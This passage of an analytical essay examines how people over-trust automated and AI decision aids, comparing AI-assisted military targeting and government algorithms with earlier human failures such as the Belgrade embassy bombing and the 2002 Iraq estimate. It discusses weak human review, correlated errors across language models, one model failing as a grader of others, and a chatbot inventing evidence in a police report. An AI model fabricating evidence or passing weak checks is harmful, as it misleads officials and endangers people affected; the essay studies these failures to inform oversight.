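A treaty is not close either. In November 2026 the states in the process gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations a month before the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible.

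### Whether the rules make things worse

Ben Green, an American scholar who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks these rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they require of people with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. The rules then have what he calls a "perverse effect", because they reduce scrutiny of a flawed system without fixing it.

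He argues, roughly, that an agency can legally use an algorithm the public might not accept as a decision-maker by adding a person who can overrule it. In his account, that person catches few errors, so the results are close to what the algorithm would have produced alone. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can both blame whoever approved the decision.

With the Dutch risk model, caseworkers formally made the decisions but couldn't see the reasons for its output. After the strike on Minab, Admiral Cooper said that humans kept the final decision on what to attack. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how a school became a target.

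Some reviewers do catch the machine's errors, so it goes too far to say that people can't. The officers who received NORAD's false alarms overruled the computer, and the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship found the error before anyone got hurt. In each case, they could check data that did not depend on the faulty output. Green's criticism is strongest where reviewers have no such data, as is true of a great many approval steps.

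His remedy is to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could reject the plan. This suits a benefit office better than an army, which won't publish how it finds targets. A committee of legislators with security clearances could perhaps stand in for the public, if the military gave it the evidence.

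### Training, design and testing

Kahn, one of the researchers behind the West Point study, agrees with Green that a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security". But she is more hopeful, because armed forces can control how their people use a machine more closely than most employers can. They can test equipment at length, write doctrine for it and train everyone who uses it.

She also gives an example in which more human control would be dangerous. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps their hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot watches and remains responsible. A rule that a person must control every step would not allow this, but American policy does, because it asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". However, that wording also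 lets a commander in a hurry decide that very little human judgment is needed.

CSET, the Georgetown centre where Kahn works, has turned this idea into practical proposals for decision-support systems. People who use them in lethal operations would have to pass an exam, and units would need regular recertification. Each unit would also have an officer who records the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. These records could give reviewers some of the feedback they usually lack. The evidence that training alone would be enough is weaker. The cadets' results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of training, and Patriot crews were still making familiar mistakes years after the Army changed their training.

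Better design could help reviewers assess recommendations in the time they have. The War on the Rocks essay proposes a second AI that raises legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. The checks that Palantir added to Maven after Minab are a modest step in that direction. The second AI would need its own sources, though, and reviewers could over-trust it too. The essay also warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. An approval step can't do much about that, since the commander can't approve a better option that the software leaves out.

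ARI wants the military to test systems before it signs a contract. Suppliers would have to document known failures, suitable uses and how well the training data represent real conditions. Testing the reviewers along with the software would also make sense. In an exercise, an agency could insert known errors among the recommendations, run the review at the speed it expects in practice, and count how many errors the reviewers catch. If they caught 5%, the agency could no longer call the approval step a safeguard. This exercise would produce the kind of evidence Green asks for, though Article 14 doesn't require it.

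### Three people for 378 uses of AI

The Pentagon has few people to organise all this. In October 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the department's "Responsible AI" programme. By February the department had reported 378 uses of AI. The division that promotes responsible use had filled three of its ten posts, and in April 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where parts of the department share their experience did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

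GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Monitoring is how an agency would find out that a system has become less accurate since its tests, which a reviewer can't tell from one case at a time. Ten projects out of 378 can't represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

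The programme's aims don't quite match the problem of over-trust either. GAO quotes the department's 2022 plan, which says that Responsible AI should overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speed up adoption. This aim is a sensible response to algorithm aversion, and rigorous testing can also make trust better calibrated. But an office that has to speed up adoption is in an awkward position when tests suggest that people should trust a system less.

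There is also political pressure to move quickly. A strategy issued in January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force. According to Gulf News, the three senators who asked for investigations of Minab and the Chinese ship complained that the strategy treats governance as an obstacle, and they criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25. GAO recommended a written charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, KJZZ reports, although its officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the empty posts.

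## How these failures differ from ordinary human error

Governments ask people to check machines because they expect people to notice the machines' mistakes. But officials and officers made terrible mistakes before they had AI to rely on. In 1999 an American crew bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it was a Yugoslav government office. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Belgrade bombing resembles the strike on the school in Minab so closely that anyone who thinks AI makes such failures different has to show how.

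### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 staff. The intended target was the headquarters of a military procurement agency about 300 metres away. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) contains the explanation the American government gave China's leaders that June.

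An intelligence officer in Washington had the agency's street address but needed exact coordinates, and none of the three available maps showed the building. The officer drew parallel lines to the agency's street from two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, then used their house numbers to estimate where the agency was. This works only if the numbers run the same way on parallel streets, and in New Belgrade they didn't. Soldiers use the method in the field to find a rough position, but it is far too crude for aiming a bomb.

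Other staff then checked whether anything near the coordinates was off limits. Every database that listed the embassy still gave the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. The list of places not to bomb had the same error as the target database, because nobody had compiled the two independently. In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet told Congress that military reviewers had only compared the coordinates with what a mapping analyst had already entered, a check he called circular. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, and its address was in the phone book. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the right address, but nobody had copied it into the databases.

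Pickering said that nobody up the chain of command questioned the location, partly because so many earlier locations had been correct. The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted their GPS for much the same reason. Tenet said people had wrongly assumed the databases were accurate, which is over-trust in a very simple machine.

One intelligence officer did have doubts. He heard of the target by chance, remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away, and phoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack. He then left for a training course, and when he got back on 7 May he found the building on that night's target list. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the bomber was on its way. The people he spoke to thought he meant the building might be another of the agency's offices, which would still have made it a fair target.

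China's government did not accept this American account. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) objected that the embassy had unmistakable symbols, whereas Pickering had said satellite pictures showed none.

If the account is right, the Belgrade error closely resembles the one at Minab. In both cases, someone in American intelligence had recorded better information where targeting staff didn't see it, and several reviews relied on the same bad record. The original mistakes differed, since a person using a map misplaced the target in Belgrade, while at Minab the wrong label was already in the database. But people can trust stale data too much even when no AI is involved.

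### An estimate that recorded its dissents

The US intelligence agencies wrote their joint estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that they had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The commission found that the agencies had too little evidence, analysed it badly, and failed to make clear how much they were assuming. It found no sign that they had distorted the evidence.

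Still, a reader of the secret version could see where agencies disagreed. In *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear programme. The bureau thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq wanted were probably for artillery rockets, not for enriching uranium. The Energy Department also doubted that the tubes were for enrichment, and the Air Force's intelligence director disputed the main purpose of Iraq's drones. The estimate also rated how confident the agencies were in their judgements, and their confidence was low about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons. However, the key judgements contain no dissent from the claim that he had chemical and biological weapons.

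The public saw much less of the doubt. A week before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA released an unclassified version. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), this version left out the confidence ratings and the agencies' detailed dissents, and dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. Without those words, the findings read as facts, although a few other cuts made the public version less alarming. So people can make a guess look certain by editing, without using a chatbot.

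### Correlated error

Several reviewers give much less protection when they share a source, as happened at Minab. Suppose 1,000 errors reach three reviewers, each of whom misses 10%. If they work independently, the first misses 100, the second misses 10 of those, and the third misses one of the 10.

| How the three reviewers work (invented figures) | Errors each one misses | Errors all three miss |
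|---|---|---|
| Independently | 100 | 1 |
| Half of each one's misses are common to all three | 100 | 50 |
| All rely on the same tool | 100 | 100 |

The middle row matters most in practice, because reviewers with different tools may still share some blind spots. In that row, only half of the reviewers' misses overlap, yet they let through 50 times as many errors as independent reviewers.

An office might try to avoid this by buying software from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how different the products are. They took language models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public rankings and, for each pair of models, looked at the questions both had got wrong. In one ranking, with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong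 answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models that Kim and colleagues knew shared an underlying design. But accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A ministry that bought both to get a second opinion would have gained little from the second model.

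The results also weaken the case for having one AI check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

The study doesn't compare models with people. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For example, most people who get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong independently give the same answer, 10 cents. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models resemble one another much more than people do on creative tasks. This suggests that models may also share more errors than people do, but it doesn't test that, because creative tasks have no wrong answers.

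In a hiring simulation from the same paper, 20 imaginary firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen at random. Shared error can explain only part of the 20%, because some applicants were unsuited to the job and competent human recruiters would also have agreed about them.

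Human reviewers can also fail together if they all consult copies of the same record, as happened in Belgrade. But that mistake concerned one building and misled a limited group of officials, while a widely used language model can give the same wrong answer to a police force, a hospital and a foreign ministry that have never been in contact. There is good evidence that different models share mistakes, but it is not yet known whether they do so more than people doing the same work.

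### Speed and volume

CIA officers began considering the Belgrade target in March, located it in mid-April and sent it to the military in late April, and the bomber struck on 7 May. Several weeks of review didn't expose the mistake, so a slower process doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an error. But those weeks gave one officer who had doubts time to hear about the target and make some phone calls. At Minab's pace, he would have had to notice one building among more than 1,000 that American forces hit in a day.

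Tenet spoke of "many hundreds of targets" in 78 days of bombing. If that meant 900, it was about 12 a day. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, or 1,000 a day. The comparison is rough because the second figure is a wartime claim by two countries, and nobody has published how many of those targets involved AI. Hehir also wants binding limits on AI weapons, so is not a neutral source. On these figures, the pace was about 80 times faster. If one target in 1,000 is a mistake, a force hitting 12 a day makes a mistake about every 12 weeks, and a force hitting 1,000 a day makes one every day. The faster force would have to cut its error rate by a factor of about 80 to make no more mistakes per day than the slower one.

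Large-scale bombing predates targeting software. Bombers destroyed whole cities in the Second World War, and Tenet remarked that in past wars nobody doubted that embassies and schools in a bombed city were in danger. Software lets militaries choose a huge number of targets one by one, and somebody has supposedly checked each of them. The public therefore expects precision, but the checks may be too cursory to ensure it.

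Software also reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting unit of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 would never have questioned a target, but the officer who doubted the Belgrade target wasn't responsible for it either, and he doubted it because he happened to remember something about the street.

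### Lost provenance

The CIA held three meetings to review the target, but no one at any of them explained how the agency's officer had found the building. The file that went to the military contained no warning that the location was an estimate, so reviewers took it as established. The officials who read about nuclear parts on a Chinese ship were in much the same position.

The origin of a mistake may be harder to trace when AI is involved. Six weeks after the bombing, Pickering could tell the Chinese which hotels the officer had used as reference points. In Birmingham, the chief constable took six weeks from the first question in Parliament just to admit that a sentence had come from Copilot. Hehir gives a worse example, in which the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths from reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024 and said it was impossible to determine whether AI had played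 a part. If that is accurate, an investigator could not even establish whether to look for a human mistake or an AI one.

However, this is mostly a matter of record-keeping. A chatbot's operator can store every question and answer automatically, whereas an officer drawing lines on a map leaves only the map. Agencies that lose track of AI output have usually failed to save records they could easily have kept.

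### Confidence without a person to question

A minister who doubts a report can send for the analyst and ask how they know. The WMD Commission urged the president to question every important assessment sharply before accepting it, and to press analysts to say how much they didn't know. Readers of the Iraq estimate could see from the dissents which departments to call.

An official can also question a chatbot, but its fluent reply is newly generated text that may not describe how it arrived at its original answer. An analyst who has copied that answer without checking can add only that it came from a chatbot. Schneider told Keating that bad intelligence officers don't tell colleagues how uncertain their data are, but an officer who uses a chatbot may not know how uncertain its answer is.

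Being able to question a human source helps only if someone questions them hard enough. Much of the American case about Iraqi biological weapons came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator. Doubts about him arose in late 2002, months before the invasion. A language model has one advantage over him, because an analyst can ask it the same question 100 times and see whether the answer changes. But this test would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

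### Evidence on demand

People have always interpreted evidence in light of what they already believe. Most US intelligence agencies thought Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear bomb and took Iraq's aluminium tubes as compelling evidence of it. The government's own centrifuge experts agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. Analysts could misinterpret the tubes, but because the tubes were real, anyone with access could measure them again and dispute the interpretation.

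A chatbot can invent evidence, as one did for the police in Birmingham. Before chatbots, an officer short of evidence could search harder, exaggerate or lie, and an officer who lied knew which part was false. Now a false claim can enter a file without anyone lying. A search engine can also reinforce a prejudice by returning pages that support it, but the officer can open those pages and see who wrote them.

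This seems to be a difference in kind, but there is little evidence for it. The human informant Curveball also told his listeners what they were ready to believe. To measure the effect, researchers could ask officers to investigate a group they had reason to suspect, give half of the officers a chatbot, and count the false claims in each report.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge argued that plant operators lose skills they no longer practise, and a study of doctors has since provided some direct evidence of this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen.

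Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to help doctors find adenomas. Zhou (2025) reviewed the study for other specialists. After the software was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had its help. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. According to The Decoder, 19 experienced doctors performed these 1,443 examinations. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

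The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It also covered only one AI system. Three months is a very short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they were used to the software highlighting things for them, in which case a few weeks without it might have restored the habit of looking carefully.

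According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection fell further in centres where it had been higher, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors were affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, whether or not it buys new equipment.

AI does help doctors while it is running. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* notes that numerous trials found higher detection with it, and The Hospitalist reported that Rees and colleagues found the same in routine practice. Suppose AI raises detection by six points when it is on, but getting used to it lowers detection by six points when it is off. Patients as a group then gain as long as doctors use it in more than half of examinations. A hospital can probably manage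 that, but an army has less control because an enemy can jam or destroy the system when the crew most needs it.

No comparable study of intelligence analysts or targeting staff has been made public. Hehir writes that people who over-rely on AI suffer "cognitive atrophy" but gives no figures. People can also lose skills by delegating to other people, as managers often do. But a machine can take over a task in every office at once, which may leave no colleague who has kept in practice.

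### Unclear responsibility

After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, CIA director George Tenet accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure, but said no single person or organisation had caused the mistake. Eleven months later, the CIA fired a mid-level employee and disciplined six others, *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000) reported. China's foreign ministry said Washington had told it that eight people were disciplined, including the one fired. The Independent reported that Tenet also commended the officer who had tried to raise the alarm.

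Software increases the number of people who can blame one another for an error. After Minab, Palantir could blame the officials who maintained the data, and those officials could blame whoever should have checked it before the attack.

Kahn expects armed forces to use rules to settle who is responsible, as they do when a ship runs aground or an aircraft crashes. They can certainly assign responsibility, since an Army board recommended a reprimand in the F/A-18 case. Unclear responsibility seems to come more from badly drafted contracts and orders than from anything about AI.

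Governments can also be more or less candid about what happened, whether or not AI was involved. In *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, Cohen and Tenet (1999) admitted the error a day after the bombing. The Pentagon still hadn't released its report on Minab more than eight months after the strike.

### The case for relying on machines

Software's failures should be weighed against the errors that people make without it. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often predict better than trained experts, and researchers have since found this in many fields, from medical diagnosis to forecasting which prisoners will reoffend. Unlike people, a formula always weighs the same facts in the same way. Formulas work best where new cases resemble old ones and somebody eventually learns the right answer. Doctors learn from laboratory tests which growths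 were dangerous, but staff who choose military targets may never find out who was in a building.

Refusing reliable automated help can also cause deaths. A doctor who switches off detection software out of pride will miss some growths that become cancers, and a Navy pilot who grabs the controls during a catapult launch is more likely to crash.

Software is easier to repair than people's habits. Robodebt produced its debts by one rule, so once the government abandoned the rule, it could find the affected debts and cancel them together. If 1,000 caseworkers had each made their own mistakes, someone would have had to reopen every file. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States told all its agencies to report whenever an embassy moved, but had to rely on many busy people to remember. Palantir, by contrast, could add its new checks to Maven for everyone who used it.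 Even so, the records that software keeps help correct errors only if someone is willing to check them.

The same uniformity that makes repairs easy also spreads errors. Suppose ten offices each write their own rules, and each has a one in ten chance of a serious flaw. On average one office gets it wrong, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they instead share software with a one in 20 chance of a serious flaw, the average falls to half an office, but the chance that all ten fail together rises to one in 20.

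Shared software may well be the better choice for benefit payments if officials watch it closely and can refund what they wrongly took. It is much harder to defend for missile warning, because officers need an independent second source, as they did in 1979 and 1980. So machines can reduce the total number of errors and still make the worst outcome more likely. Which matters more depends on how much of the harm can be repaired.

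### The cases side by side

In this table, the number exposed is the number of people the error affected or put at risk, whether or not over-trust was the main cause. The Dutch figure, for example, includes parents whose troubles did not begin with the risk model.

| Case | Who relied on what | Number exposed | Check that failed | Time to discovery | Could the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
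| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | Reviewers, on a misplaced target and old databases | 3 killed, 20 injured | A no-strike list with the same old address | The day after the attack | No |
| Iraq estimate, 2002 | Politicians, on the agencies' joint judgement | Everyone caught up in the war | Dissents that the public version left out | Over a year | No |
| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Officers, on a GPS display | 1,509 on board | Comparison with a second instrument | About 33 hours | Yes, for about $7 million |
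| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Officials, on averaged income | 433,000 people | Legal advice and tribunal rulings that officials did not act on | Lawyers warned in 2014, and the practice stopped in 2019 | The debts, but not the deaths |
| Dutch childcare benefit, from 2013 | Caseworkers, on a risk score | Over 43,000 recognised victims | Review by staff who could not see the reasons for a score | About seven years until the regulator's report | Partly and slowly |
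| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew, on their expectation of an attack | 290 killed | Reading the altitude correctly | After the missiles hit | No |
| Patriot, 2003 | Crews and a director, on false missile tracks | 3 killed | The radio identification query and the order to fire | After the missiles hit | No |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Officers, on scores | Reportedly up to 37,000 listed, and people near them | A check of about 20 seconds | A sample showed errors after two weeks, but their extent is still unknown | No |
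| Minab, 2026 | Planners, on an old label and perhaps on Maven | Over 150 killed | Several reviews of the same record | An analyst noticed changes by 2019, but staff acted on the error only after the strike | No |
| Birmingham, 2025 | A safety group, on a police paper | Maccabi Tel Aviv's travelling supporters | Validation by the force's own intelligence staff | About 11 weeks | No, the match was over |
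| Chinese ship, 2026 | Planners, on a chatbot's finding in a standard report | The ship's crew and the boarding party, at least | Review before the report went out | Shortly before the boarding | No lasting harm reported |
| Nuclear false alarms, 1979, 1980 and 1983 | Warning staff, on computer displays, though not for long | Much of the world | None, since people compared the alarms with other evidence | Minutes | No lasting harm |
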